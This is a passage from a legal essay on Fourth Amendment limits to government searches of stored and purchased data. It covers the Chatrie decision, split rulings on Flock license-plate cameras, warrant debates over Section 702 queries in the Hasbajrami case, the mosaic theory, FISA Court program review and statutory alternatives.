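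The decision does not settle whether the government may buy location data without a warrant. Kagan wrote that police intrude on a person's privacy "when they demand the information", and Google had answered a demand. An agency that pays a willing seller can argue that it demanded nothing. But the privacy interest in *Chatrie* belonged to the phone's user, and Kagan rejected the idea that people's ordinary use of their phones left companies free to pass such information to the government. A company that sells the data is also passing it on. The case for buying location data without a warrant is therefore weaker than it was before June 2026, though no majority of the Court has rejected it.

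Gorsuch's approach could help either side. Google had promised to protect Chatrie's data against unauthorized disclosure, which strengthened his claim to own it. If another app's terms let the company sell a user's location data, that user would have a weaker claim.

Purchases may also matter more than they did when the police investigated Chatrie. In July 2025 Google began keeping Location History on users' own devices, and it told the Supreme Court that it could no longer answer this kind of warrant for that data. Apple, Lyft, Snapchat and Uber have also received such warrants, but only Google is known to have responded. The Court has protected people against a method that police can no longer use with Google, its main target, while the FBI continues to buy commercial data.

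Nor did the Court say in *Chatrie* whether an agency needs a warrant to analyze data it already holds. Kagan was deciding whether the police had conducted a search when they acquired the data, and nothing in the holding requires a second warrant afterwards, although her worry about an all-encompassing database might seem to apply just as well to one on the government's own computers. A ruling that compiling records can itself be a search would go further than the Court has.

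*Riley v. California* (2014) makes it harder to say that only collection matters. The police already had an arrested man's phone, but the Supreme Court required a warrant to search it. Supporters of the collection-only view can answer that the police had the phone but not yet the information on it. That answer is less convincing for a database of intercepted messages that nobody has opened, which resembles Riley's phone more than the detective's two files.

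In the other case, *Maryland v. King* (2013), the Court upheld a DNA collection program partly because state law regulated how officials could use the records. Alito cited the case to show that legislatures can set the rules for new methods, but it also shows that later use can affect whether collection was reasonable. The collection-only view may be able to account for this if the uses stay the same, but language models make new uses possible.

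### License-plate databases

License-plate readers are the closest test so far. The cameras photograph passing cars, and an officer can later look up in a database where a particular car has been. On the collection-only view, photographing a plate on a public road is not a search, because anyone may do it, so looking up the photographs is not a search either.

Before *Chatrie*, federal courts mostly accepted this view. The Congressional Research Service reports that some defendants challenged the database lookup rather than the photograph of their license plate, but judges generally refused to give plate records the same protection as the phone records in *Carpenter*. Some judges warned that the answer could change if police tracked one person for a long time or the databases became more complete. In a pole-camera case, an appeals court raised the possibility of combining such footage with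 facial recognition or AI to build a much fuller picture of someone's life. Baltimore police had recorded a large part of the city from the air for 12 hours a day, and the full Fourth Circuit had already found that system unconstitutional. Supporters of the collection-only view can accept that ruling, because the recording was the problem.

District judges have disagreed since June 2026, mostly about cameras made by Flock. In September one court held that using them was not a search, according to Reason's *Use of Flock Cameras Is Not a Fourth Amendment "Search," District Court* (2026). On October 1 Judge Sara Hill, a federal judge in Oklahoma, reached the opposite conclusion in a drug trafficking case. Hill found that a deputy had looked up a car "for no apparent reason" except its California plate. He got back a month of records with more than fifty sightings in several states. Hill threw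 out the evidence, relying repeatedly on *Chatrie*, and wrote that such searches were "approaching dragnet-type law enforcement practice" (Smalley, *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence*, 2026).

In November a defendant in Alabama asked for the same result. Judge Bill Lewis refused, saying that Hill's reasoning did not persuade him (Sanders, 2026, *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*). Lewis relied on an older rule that drivers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their movements on public roads.

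Both judges can find support in *Chatrie*. The older rule comes from *United States v. Knotts* (1983), in which police followed a car using a radio beeper. Kagan confined *Knotts* to that rudimentary technology, which helps Hill. But she also stressed that phones go into homes and cars on public roads do not, which helps Lewis. The amount of data also favors Lewis. Location History would typically record a phone more than 21,000 times in a month, compared with about fifty sightings in Oklahoma. Fifty sightings are still enough to show roughly where someone has traveled, and the number will rise as police install more cameras.

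Hill's ruling directly challenges the collection-only view, because the photographs already existed and the deputy only looked them up. A supporter might reply that the deputy was collecting new information, since the sightings came from several states and his office probably did not have them. That reply would not apply to a lookup in a department's own records. It also counts a search of stored data as collection whenever agencies share a database.

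Commentators disagree about how courts will rule on Flock cameras. Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, reads recent federal and state cases as a sign that the cameras are unconstitutional. Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras still* (2026) describes the challenges as unlikely to succeed, and *US judge rules a warrantless Flock search was unconstitutional* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Flock expects a higher court to overturn Hill's decision. Tokson's reading seems premature after the Alabama decision. Neither ruling binds other courts, so for now federal judges may differ on whether to suppress evidence from the same kind of lookup.

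## The view that each search of stored data about a person needs a warrant

Judge Hill's ruling in Oklahoma treated a lookup in stored records as a search. Supporters of the second view would make that the general rule. They accept that an agency may collect a foreigner's email without a warrant, but they think officials should have to show a judge probable cause before searching it for information about a particular American.

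Elizabeth Goitein (2026) of the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University's law school, argued for this view in testimony to the Senate. To use Section 702, the government must certify that it is not trying to reach particular, known Americans, but once it has the messages, its rules let staff search them for such Americans. Goitein calls this "a bait and switch". An agent would need a warrant or an individual FISA order to intercept the Ohio student's email directly, but needs neither to find the same email in the stored data.

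The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) agrees. In June 2026, it demanded a warrant requirement from Congress in Guariglia's *The 702 Ultimatum: Warrant Requirement or Bust* (2026). Three pending bills would also require a warrant before officials access Americans' information in stored Section 702 data, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026).

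Two legal arguments support this view, and they cover different data. The first is that searching stored messages is a separate act from collecting them. This argument works for email because people already have a privacy interest in what they write. The second, known as the mosaic theory, is that combining many records can be a search even when looking at any one of them is not. Supporters need the mosaic theory for license-plate sightings, card payments and most of what agencies buy.

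### The Second Circuit's ruling in Hasbajrami

In September 2011 federal agents arrested Agron Hasbajrami, a lawful permanent resident, as he was about to fly from New York to Turkey with a tent, boots and cold-weather gear. He had been emailing a man abroad who he thought belonged to a terrorist group, and who had explained how to get into Pakistan to join it. Hasbajrami pleaded guilty and received a 15-year sentence. In 2014 the government told him for the first time that some of its evidence came from Section 702. Judge John Gleeson let Hasbajrami withdraw his plea because he had asked his lawyers about warrantless wiretaps before entering it. But Gleeson refused to exclude the evidence, and Hasbajrami pleaded guilty again and appealed.

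Gleeson agreed with the government that it would be "perverse" to let officials read everything they had lawfully collected but restrict a narrower search of the same messages. This is probably the best short statement of the collection-only view. In *United States v. Agron Hasbajrami* (2019), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit rejected that view, although it upheld the collection itself.

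The judges accepted that the FBI needs no new warrant to look through a crime-scene box in its evidence locker. But they pointed to *Riley*, the seized-phone case, and to a tax case in which agents had seized nine computers under a warrant. The agents kept adding search terms until they found evidence that the owner supported Chechen terrorist groups. Another appeals court held that the agents needed a new warrant to search for such evidence, even though they already had the computers.

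The amount of stored data also mattered. By 2011 the government was collecting about 250 million messages a year under Section 702, so analysts may not have read each one as it arrived. If the FBI can search all of them in case it finds something about one person, the court wrote, the search looks "more like a general warrant". The statute forbids targeting Americans, but the NSA might also have collected so much about one American by accident that the total resembles what targeting that person would have produced.

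This answers Gleeson's point fairly well. The government keeps the engineer's messages to watch the engineer. An analyst who comes across the student while reading them for that purpose is doing what the program is for, but one who retrieves everything about the student is investigating someone else.

The court concluded that a search of the stored data is "a separate Fourth Amendment event that, in itself, must be reasonable." It left open when, "if ever", such a search needs a warrant, and suggested that the FBI may have more freedom to search its own files than the NSA's much larger archive. The government had refused at oral argument to say whether it had searched for Hasbajrami, so the judges sent the case back to find out.

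### The trial court's ruling

Agents turned out to have run dozens of searches over several months. In *United States v. Hasbajrami*, the trial judge, DeArcy Hall (2025), decided a question the appeals court had avoided, whether such searches need a warrant. She reasoned that if looking for someone in stored data is a search, the ordinary rule applies, and officials need a warrant unless they can show an exception. Otherwise the government could collect Americans' messages and search them "on demand without limitation".

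That reasoning skips a step, because a search can raise a Fourth Amendment question without requiring a warrant. Collecting the messages also raised one, and the Second Circuit had held that it needed no warrant, mainly because the targets were foreigners abroad, whom the amendment does not protect. That reason does not cover a search for a man living in Brooklyn, so searching without a warrant needs a different justification.

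One of the government's arguments was that a warrant would be "anomalous" because staff must review the messages anyway to decide which ones to keep. DeArcy Hall compared this to prosecutors claiming they may read a defendant's letters to his lawyer because a separate team has already read them to filter them out. Goitein says that no agency's rules require such a review, and that it would be impossible with close to a billion new messages a year. If she is right, the government's argument fails on the facts, though software that can read every message might make it plausible again.

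The government also relied on a foreign intelligence exception, which several appeals courts have accepted but the Supreme Court has never recognized. DeArcy Hall applied a two-part test from the court that reviews the FISA Court's decisions. The government showed that the searches served a purpose beyond ordinary law enforcement, but not that a warrant would have interfered with that purpose. Agents may have to intercept a live message quickly before someone deletes it, but a stored message remains available. The government never explained what a warrant would have delayed over those months. FISA also has an emergency procedure, under which the Attorney General can approve surveillance at once and apply to the court within seven days. Officials had used it on Hasbajrami in September 2011. DeArcy Hall added that the searches would have been unreasonable even if the exception had applied.

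According to the Congressional Research Service, DeArcy Hall was the first federal judge to hold that such searches require a warrant, but she still let prosecutors keep the evidence against Hasbajrami. She found that the agents had acted in good faith, because in 2011 they were following court-approved rules and could not have known that they needed a warrant. She also limited the ruling to this case and declined to judge the rules with the changes Congress has made since 2018.

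Hasbajrami appealed again, and the case was still pending in March 2026. The Second Circuit has heard argument, according to the ACLU. The ACLU's brief with EFF (2025) urges the court to hold that these searches presumptively require a warrant and that no foreign-intelligence exception applies here. A ruling for Hasbajrami would not bind the FISA Court, which held in 2024 that agencies may run such searches without a warrant. An agency could therefore follow the FISA Court's rules and still risk losing its evidence in a New York court.

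The exception may also be a loophole. The Congressional Research Service reports a criticism that DeArcy Hall presumed that searches for information about Americans serve national security, and that the government therefore need only explain better next time why a warrant would have slowed it down.

### The mosaic theory

Hasbajrami had a privacy interest in his emails before anyone searched for them, but the budget officer in the leak investigation may have none in a card payment at a halal butcher or a photograph of her license plate. She would want to protect the profile that software can build from hundreds of such records.

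The idea comes from the appeals court decision that the Supreme Court reviewed in *United States v. Jones*. Judge Douglas Ginsburg accepted that anyone on the street may watch a car make one trip. But nobody watches all of a stranger's trips for 28 days, and together those trips show what Ginsburg called "a way of life" (Brazeal, *Mass Seizure and Mass Search*, 2020).

In the Supreme Court, the five justices who thought the tracking intruded on privacy reasoned similarly in their concurring opinions. Justice Alito, writing for four of them, said the tracking had become a search before four weeks were up, but did not say exactly when. Justice Sonia Sotomayor's concern is closer to the one that AI raises, because she focused more on what the government could work out from the record, including a person's religion, politics and sex life.

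The full Fourth Circuit went furthest in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021). People appeared in the aerial photographs only as unrecognizable dots, but police kept the images for 45 days and could follow a dot from a crime scene to a house, then compare its route with data from street cameras and license-plate readers. The majority held that accessing the data was a search because of what police could deduce from the whole of people's movements. Under that wording, the search happens when police consult the record, not when the cameras make it.

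Orin Kerr, a law professor, set out the main objection in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2012). Courts normally judge each step of an investigation separately, such as when an officer watches a man, stops him and pats him down. Under the mosaic theory, a judge asks whether acts that are not searches individually amount to a search together, and nobody can say at what point that happens. Yet an officer on the tenth day of tracking, or an analyst about to add a fourth database, needs to know whether to get a warrant. The theory also fits badly with the rule that a search's legality is judged when it starts.

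Kerr's objection does not apply to the argument about stored email. Goitein cites him among the scholars who think a search of stored Section 702 data needs its own Fourth Amendment analysis.

Brazeal replies that courts have been assessing police actions in combination for decades. To decide whether police have detained someone on the street, a judge considers everything the officers did together, such as blocking the way, keeping an identity card or calling for backup, and asks whether a reasonable person would have felt free to leave. Brazeal also doubts that there is a natural way to divide police work into steps. Tracking someone by GPS for 28 days could just as well be one long act as a series of acts, one for each trip.

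This shows that courts already add facts together in Fourth Amendment cases, but it does not help the analyst much. A street stop usually lasts minutes, and the officer can see what the other person sees. A profile may draw on years of records from several agencies, and its subject never knows about it. Alito's more practical answer in *Jones* was that police who are unsure can always ask for a warrant. That works if they already have probable cause against someone.

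Courts could also set a limit on how much data officials can collect without a warrant, such as the seven days in *Carpenter*. They would have to keep lowering it, because better software can work out more from the same records, as the Netflix experiments showed.

*Chatrie* avoided this problem for phone location data by treating access to even two hours of it as a search. Supporters of the mosaic theory no longer need the theory for that data, but they still need it for records that officials may look at one by one. Justice Kagan's impatience with time limits suggests that the Court would not welcome new ones.

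### Early leads and emergencies

Intelligence officials object that a warrant would come too late or not at all. They often search for an American's name as the first step in checking a possible threat, when they "may not have probable cause", according to an ODNI statement that the Congressional Research Service quotes. FBI Director Kash Patel told senators that agents cannot get warrants "in real time" and still protect the public. The usual exceptions to a warrant requirement answer the objection about delay much better than the one about probable cause.

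A House amendment that failed 212 to 212 in 2024 shows what those exceptions are. It would have required officials to get a warrant or an individual FISA order before reading an American's messages, except in an emergency, with the person's consent, or for certain searches about cyberattacks. Under the emergency exception, the FBI could have immediately searched for the name of a man it believed was about to plant a bomb. If a hospital was hacked, the FBI could have asked it for permission to search for its addresses, or used the cyberattack exception if the search qualified.

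Consent would also have covered some searches that embarrassed the bureau. It once searched the data for Darin LaHood, a member of Congress, reportedly because it feared that a foreign government was targeting him. Agents could have asked for his consent first. Consent is less useful when the possible victim may also be an accomplice, because asking would reveal the investigation.

The exceptions help least with weak early leads. FISA's emergency procedure lets agents postpone the paperwork, but the Attorney General must still find that the facts support an order. Suppose a foreign intelligence service tells the FBI that a man in Denver once shared an apartment with a bomb-maker. Agents do not have probable cause, they have no particular reason to think he is about to act, and they will not want to ask for his consent. Under a warrant rule, they could not search the stored data for his name.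 They could still interview people and check public records, and an analyst who came across him while reading the bomb-maker's messages could pass that on.

It is hard to tell how much the government would lose, but the public evidence favors Goitein. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog with access to classified material, reported in 2023 that it had received "little justification" for the value of nearly five million FBI searches over four years. The government pointed to a handful of successes, but Goitein writes that in each one it seems agents could have obtained a warrant or consent, or used the emergency exception. But a list of successes would leave out searches that turned up nothing, which may also have some value because they let agents drop a lead.

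Brazeal suggests a compromise for digital searches in general. Officials would need probable cause for the most intrusive searches, but the rest would require only reasonable suspicion, the lower standard police must meet to stop someone on the street. That might help with the man in Denver, although it is hard to call reading someone's email a minor intrusion.

The other practical worry is the court's workload. Lawfare warned of a "tidal wave" of applications to the FISA Court, whose 11 judges serve part time and issued 352 individual orders in 2023. Goitein replies that most proposals would let the FBI first check whether the American had been in touch with a target. The government's figures imply that this would remove 98% of the applications, leaving about 110 for 2024. At the same rate, the FBI's 7,413 search terms in 2025 would lead to about 150 applications, about half the number of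 individual orders the court issued that year.

The real number would probably be higher, because the 98% figure dates from when the FBI ran far more searches, and agents have presumably dropped the least promising ones since then. If 10% of the 2025 terms had led to an application, the court would have received about 740 applications. It would need more judges or staff to handle them, which Congress could provide.

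### Searches that name nobody

A warrant rule of this kind depends on someone looking for a known person. DeArcy Hall ruled on searches that used terms connected with Hasbajrami, and the debate in Congress is about terms that identify Americans. An analyst could instead ask a language model for "anyone who seems to be helping the engineer get parts out of the country". The software might return the Ohio student, whom the analyst had never heard of.

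Agencies have already had trouble deciding what counts as a search for an American, even without language models. An FBI tool let agents open a foreign target's messages, choose from a list of people who had been in contact with the target, and read those people's messages. The bureau did not count this as a query, so it kept no record of how often agents picked an American. Justice Department lawyers later decided that it was a query. Officials may also search the stored data, without suspicion, for any foreigner who applies to travel to the United States, and some of the messages they find will be from Americans.

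Goitein would require a warrant for queries "designed to extract" Americans' communications. That wording is better than a list of names because it would probably cover a request for "Americans who helped the engineer", though it might not cover a request for "people who helped the engineer".

Congress could require a warrant at a later stage, before an analyst opens any American's messages that the software has found. By then the software has already analyzed the messages, and the analyst may have learned everything that matters from its summary. The analyst would also need probable cause to get the warrant, and the summary would be the obvious source. If judges accept that, the government could use a search that no judge approved to justify opening the messages.

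## The view that court-approved rules for a whole program are enough

An analyst who asks software for "people who helped the engineer" has named no American, so a warrant rule might not apply. The FISA Court's rules would still apply, because almost every search of Section 702 data must meet them, whoever it is about. Supporters of program approval see this as an advantage. They want judges to examine the rules for a whole system and check how agencies follow them, but leave individual searches to the agencies.

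### How the FISA Court reasons

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) approved that year's rules for three of the four Section 702 certifications. It relied on reasoning from the court's earlier opinions, which *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* explains and defends.

The court starts with the foreign-intelligence exception, which applies when the government's purpose goes beyond ordinary law enforcement and a warrant would hinder that purpose. Foreigners abroad have no Fourth Amendment rights, but the Americans who write to them do, so the court needs the exception to cover their side of the conversation. All four appeals courts that have ruled on this collection allowed it, and some gave further reasons. The Ninth Circuit thought that people lose some of their privacy in a message when they send it to someone else. The Tenth Circuit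 compared the Americans' messages to evidence that officers see in plain view during a lawful search.

A search without a warrant must still be reasonable, so the court weighs how far the program intrudes on people's privacy against how much it helps the government. It gives national security great weight, calling it a "particularly intense" interest.

To assess privacy, the court considers all three sets of rules together. The targeting rules limit the store to the messages of foreigners who probably have foreign intelligence. The minimization rules make agencies delete or mask much of what they hold about Americans. The querying rules require a foreign intelligence reason for almost every search. In the earlier example, the NSA has the Ohio student's email only because the engineer knows about missile parts, staff should eventually delete the medical appointment, and nobody may look up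 the student out of curiosity.

The court concludes that these rules make later searches reasonable. It judges the searches as part of the "program as a whole" and does not require each one to qualify for its own exception. It accepts that searching the data for a particular American is a "further, post-acquisition intrusion" on that person's privacy, but thinks the rules limit the intrusion enough.

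How much a warrant requirement would slow the government depends heavily on whether a judge considers the whole program or one search. Requiring a warrant for each of about 350,000 foreign targets would slow the program down. Requiring one before agents searched stored messages for Agron Hasbajrami might not have caused delay, and the trial judge in his case found that the government had not shown that it would have.

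*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* sides with the FISA Court, arguing that a seized phone can reveal someone's whole life, while the Section 702 store contains only what an American wrote to foreign targets. That fairly describes the student's case, since he or she wrote to one engineer. The argument is less convincing for a journalist or aid worker who writes to dozens of people abroad, and software can infer a good deal from a few messages.

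The balancing can also go against the government. In February 2025 the court approved the drug certification but rejected the NSA's and CIA's minimization and querying rules for it, although it had already approved similar rules for the other three certifications. The difference was whose messages the agencies would collect. A drug target needs no tie to a foreign government or terrorist group, and the court thought it "virtually guaranteed" that many of the messages would contain no foreign intelligence. Many of those might concern Americans. If the reasonableness of the rules can depend on what the data contains, it should also be able to depend on how well software can read that data.

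### What an analyst must show

With a few exceptions, each search of the store must pass three tests. The analyst must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts that make the search reasonably likely to find it, and design the search to avoid bringing up other material unnecessarily. Looking up a neighbor fails the first test, and acting on a hunch fails the second. Searching for only a common surname would probably fail the third.

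This standard is easier to meet than probable cause. It requires the analyst to expect useful information, but not to suspect the American of anything. The student could be innocent and still be a proper subject for a search if the engineer was likely to have mentioned the missile parts in a reply.

In 2024 Congress added rules for the FBI in the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's staff report, *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), describes who must approve a search before an agent runs it.

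| FBI search | Who must approve it |
|---|---|
| Any search for a U.S. person | A supervisor or an FBI lawyer |
| A religious organization, or someone prominent in one | An FBI lawyer |
| A batch of terms run under one justification, such as fifty numbers from a terrorist's phone | An FBI lawyer |
| A political figure or organization, a journalist or a news outlet | The FBI's deputy director |

Agents may skip the approval for an ordinary U.S.-person search if it could help prevent death or serious injury. Political appointees may not approve searches. Staff must take yearly training, with a test after each part, and must opt in to include Section 702 data when they search several databases at once. The act also bans searches meant only to find evidence of a crime, unless they might save a life or the government needs them to meet its duties in litigation. The Justice Department audits every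 U.S.-person search, and the FBI's own auditors also conduct a weekly review.

Most of these procedures were already in place, as the Brennan Center points out, but putting them in a statute still mattered. The FBI had also required prior approval for searches about people with ties to American universities, which might have covered the student. Congress left that rule out of the act, and the bureau dropped it.

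After the FBI tightened its rules, the number of U.S.-person terms it searched fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose by about a third in 2025. The board's staff welcomed the drop but worried that agents were avoiding proper searches because of paperwork, audits and fear of discipline. Justice Department lawyers had heard that some agents were reading messages by hand instead. This complicates the argument that only a warrant rule would discourage useful searches. Searches about political, religious and media figures rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. The bureau attributed the increase to operational need and greater familiarity with the rules but had not formally studied it.

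A request for "people who helped the engineer" would have to pass the three tests, so program approval covers searches that name nobody. But the extra approvals and the full audit apply only when a term is likely to identify a specific American, so an analyst could use this request to find the student without either.

### Klein's case against a court order for each search

Adam Klein, who directs a security law center at the University of Texas, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that Congress should keep these rules and not require a court order for each search (*Review and Reform*, 2026). Like the intelligence officials, he thinks that requirement would block early searches, before agents have probable cause. He also considers the intrusion modest, because the FBI can search only its small part of the collection and every target is a foreigner abroad.

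Klein adds that the Supreme Court has never required the government to get a warrant to look in a database that the government created and maintains. Unlike the phone in *Riley*, which belonged to the man police had arrested, the Section 702 database belongs to the government, and the people whose messages are in it cannot change or delete them. Klein argues that once an intelligence officer has lawfully read an email, its writer does not regain an expectation of privacy in it.

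Klein has a good answer to Judge DeArcy Hall's comparison with a defendant's letters to his lawyer. The team that filters such letters is meant to keep them from investigators, while the first analyst and the agent who searches later are both looking for intelligence. But his argument works best for messages that someone has read, since he can say only that an analyst could have read the rest. His point about ownership also goes further than program approval needs, because a government that may freely search its own database would not need a court to approve the rules either.

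### What the searches have achieved

Supporters often cite figures for the whole program. According to the board's staff, 63% of the articles in the President's Daily Brief in 2025 contained Section 702 information that the NSA had reported. The CIA's director credited the program with 90% of the agency's successful interdictions of synthetic drugs. These figures are good evidence for collecting foreigners' messages, but they do not measure how much searches for Americans contribute. A warrant rule for those searches would not stop the collection.

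The best public example of a search for an American comes from 2023, when the FBI disrupted a potentially imminent attack by a man in the United States who had researched specific infrastructure sites. The FBI stopped the plot less than a month after it first identified him and searched for him, and agents kept searching as he moved between messaging platforms. Klein describes what is probably the same case, which the FBI revealed in 2024. He says the search uncovered a link to a foreign terrorist group and that the suspect already had the means to attack.

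This suggests that an early search can matter. The public account does not include what else agents knew when they ran the first search, so outsiders cannot tell whether a judge would have approved it or whether the emergency exception would have applied. By the later searches, agents probably had enough evidence for a warrant.

The other examples are thinner:

- Searches gave diplomats information about Americans detained abroad, which contributed to the safe return of several of them. The board's staff do not name the hostages or the countries.
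- Searches helped to prevent the possible illegal transfer of technology that could be used to make biological weapons. Klein quotes a short government summary.
- Searches helped to stop a foreign government from tricking an American into handing over information about weapons of mass destruction. This also comes from a government summary.

Klein's historical example is Nidal Hasan, the Army major who carried out the Fort Hood shooting in 2009. The government had collected emails between Hasan and the cleric Anwar al-Awlaki, and a commission later found that investigators should have searched the database for Awlaki's replies. The case shows the danger of leaving stored messages unread. It is less relevant to a warrant rule for Section 702, because Awlaki was a US citizen whom the program could not have targeted, and the investigators failed to run a search they could have run.

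The staff drew much of their evidence from correspondence with the agencies, and the fuller version of their report is classified. They did not say how many searches produced anything useful. Their report is also much more favorable in tone than the full board's 2023 report. The board did not vote on the 2026 report because it no longer had enough members. Its one remaining member, Beth Williams, had written a separate statement with a colleague in 2023. The change in tone may therefore be partly due to who was left on the board, as well as to new evidence.

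### Approving a tool instead of a search

An advantage of program approval is that a court can examine an agency's whole AI system. Suppose the NSA proposes a language model that ranks everyone in the data store by how likely they are to be helping the engineer. A judge who receives a warrant application for the student would see one name from that list and perhaps a summary of the evidence. A court reviewing the program could ask what data the model uses, how often it is wrong and who sees the ranking. It could also order the agency to hide Americans' names until a lawyer approves revealing them, and that condition would apply to every use of the tool.

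The FISA Court already does some of this. When it reviewed the CIA's processing system in 2024, it also considered whether the agency was likely to use the system lawfully, according to ODNI (2024). In April 2025, the court approved the amended drug rules and required reports on staff training, quarterly figures on searches for Americans, and random samples of those searches with their written reasons and results.

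Random samples would be especially useful with AI, because a model's error rate can be measured only over many cases. In Wen and Li's experiment, the names that models marked as high confidence were far more reliable than the rest. With such figures, a court could forbid agents to act on any result below a certain confidence level. A judge couldn't work out that level from a single application.

### What the court is told

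This approach depends on the government describing its tools accurately. FBI agents had used a filter to pick out a foreign target's contacts since 2014. Justice Department reviewers noticed the problem in August 2024 and decided in February 2025 that using the filter counted as a search. Until then, the court approved rules for searches without knowing that this tool ran some of them outside those rules. The FBI switched the filter off and later restored it with the required prompts and records.

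The board's staff thought the privacy risk had been small, because the filter almost always showed agents messages that their first search had already found. Courts would excuse too much if they applied that reasoning to AI, because a language model could build a detailed profile of the student entirely from messages that an earlier search had returned.

The court can order changes once it knows about a problem. In March 2026 it approved another year of rules, and The American Prospect (2026), citing the New York Times, reported that the ruling requires agencies to "re-engineer the filter tools" to comply with the rules on searches for Americans. But the opinion is still secret. The government's 180-day deadline to release a version of it passed in September, according to Baratta (2026), in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*. Laperruque (2026),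 in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, argues that the government is breaking the law to hide its own misconduct. EPIC, a privacy group, has sued for the opinion, which it calls the only legal document keeping the program in operation. Outsiders cannot yet judge whether the court understood the tools or whether its remedy is adequate.

### The outside advisers

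In an ordinary trial, the defendant's lawyer would test the government's account. The student does not know about the case and has no lawyer in it. Since 2024, the court has therefore had to appoint at least one outside adviser, called an amicus curiae ("friend of the court"), for each yearly review, unless it finds that the appointment would be inappropriate or cause undue delay.

The advisers' objections can lead to tighter rules. They worried that the drug certification would expose more information about Americans when the NSA checks foreigners who want to travel to the United States. The government responded by narrowing what the NSA may pass on from those checks.

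The lawyers whom the court appoints also work quickly, and mostly on questions that the court gives them. In 2025 the government filed its proposed rules on January 17, the court appointed two lawyers on January 21, and they filed their brief on February 11. Both were already advising on the drug certification. They told the court that the few changes to the rules raised no concerns and that its earlier reasoning still applied. The court normally has to rule within 60 days, although it can take longer in extraordinary circumstances. FISA also lets it appoint technical experts, so it could ask an engineer to test a language model. But 60 days is not long to test a system that reads hundreds of millions of messages.

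Congress also gave certain members and their staff the right to attend the court's proceedings. The Justice Department's procedures bar them from taking notes, limit whom they can talk to afterwards and exclude them from some parts of the proceedings. Klein, who otherwise wants Congress to leave the 2024 reforms alone, supports a bill to remove these restrictions.

### When the tool changes after approval

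The yearly review focuses on changes to the written rules. In March 2025, for example, the court reapproved the targeting rules in a single paragraph because they were identical to the previous version. That is sensible when people do the work, but an agency could replace one language model with another without changing its rules, and the new model might infer illnesses or political views that the old one missed. Even the same model could behave differently after the agency connected it to purchased location data.

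The court could require the government to report such changes and test the new version before analysts use it. The FBI set a small precedent when it promised to notify the court before turning its filter back on. But officials must first recognize that a change matters legally, and for about ten years nobody at the FBI treated the filter as a search.

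## The view that statutes limiting purchase and use should do the work

The FISA Court can ask about a tool like the FBI's filter because the government must submit its Section 702 rules to the court every year. No court conducts a similar review of the location records that agencies buy or the tax and benefit files they keep. Supporters of the fourth view want legislatures to write rules for all this data. A statute would specify what agencies may buy, which records they may combine, what they may infer, how long they may keep the results and what they may do to someone based on those results.

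### Why a judge's yes or no may not be enough

Suppose a benefits agency runs a model every night over the records of 40 million people and gives each person a fraud score. New wages and addresses arrive daily, so the scores keep changing. If the agency applied for a warrant, it would be unclear what the judge was approving. The agency has no probable cause against most of the 40 million, so a judge who applied the usual standard would refuse, even if the model only looked for people paid twice by mistake. A judge who approved it anyway would have seen only one night's data and one version of the model.

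A legislature can directly regulate what agencies do with data. It could let an agency look for duplicate payments but not guess who is pregnant, and require an employee to check the records before anyone loses a benefit. It can also ban a use completely, whereas a warrant requirement only stops officials who lack the evidence to get a warrant. And the rules would apply even to people who never go to court because they don't know the agency has scored them.

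### Friedman and the all-or-nothing problem

Barry Friedman, a law professor at New York University, has developed this view in several articles. His Policing Project also filed a brief in *Chatrie* that supported neither side. Chatrie argued that any warrant to search Google's whole location database was a general warrant, a position that would put the data permanently out of reach. The government argued that the police had not conducted a search.

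The brief traces both positions to the same rule. If a court calls something a search, police normally need probable cause and a warrant, and if it does not, the Fourth Amendment imposes no limits. A judge who thinks a tool is valuable, but that its use could not meet the warrant standard, is therefore under pressure to say that using it is not a search. The results have been erratic. One New York court held that obtaining three days of phone location records was a search, and another held that obtaining four days was not.

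Friedman would count more police methods as searches but would not always require a traditional warrant for them. The Supreme Court took this approach in *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), which required warrants for housing inspections but let inspectors get one for a whole area, based on factors such as the buildings' condition, without suspecting any particular owner. The Court later upheld drunk-driving checkpoints where state guidelines, not individual officers, determined the locations. In a case about junkyards, it accepted that an inspection statute could be a "constitutionally adequate substitute for a warrant". The Policing Project wants a good enough statute to be able to replace a warrant for data searches too, with courts deciding what is good enough.

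These comparisons only go so far. A driver knows about the checkpoint and is soon on the way home, and a housing inspector looks at the wiring, not the tenant's religion. A database search can cover years of someone's life without that person knowing. But the safeguards in the brief are also much stricter than those for junkyards. They could apply to the earlier leak investigation, in which an agency profiled 3,000 employees, in roughly this way:

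| Safeguard | What it might require in the leak investigation |
|---|---|
| More evidence for more intrusive searches | Relevance to the inquiry for a few records; probable cause for months of someone's movements |
| Limits on the type of crime | No location data unless the leak was a serious offense |
| Protection for sensitive places | A higher standard for visits to hospitals and mosques |
| Checks on accuracy | Other evidence that the budget officer met the reporter, before anyone acts on the match |
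| Deletion | A deadline for erasing the profiles of everyone else |
| Oversight | A judge's approval at each stage, detailed logs and regular audits |

Friedman's approach keeps a role for judges, and some states have adopted parts of it. Maryland, for example, limits police use of facial recognition to serious offenses, and Tennessee generally requires police to delete license-plate data after 90 days.

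In *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court accepted the first half of the brief's argument, that the police had conducted a search, but did not say whether a statute could substitute for a warrant.

### Slobogin on programs without suspects

Christopher Slobogin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, also thinks courts have adhered too rigidly to the warrant requirement. In *Virtual Searches* (2022), he proposes four levels of justification, requiring stronger evidence for more intrusive searches.

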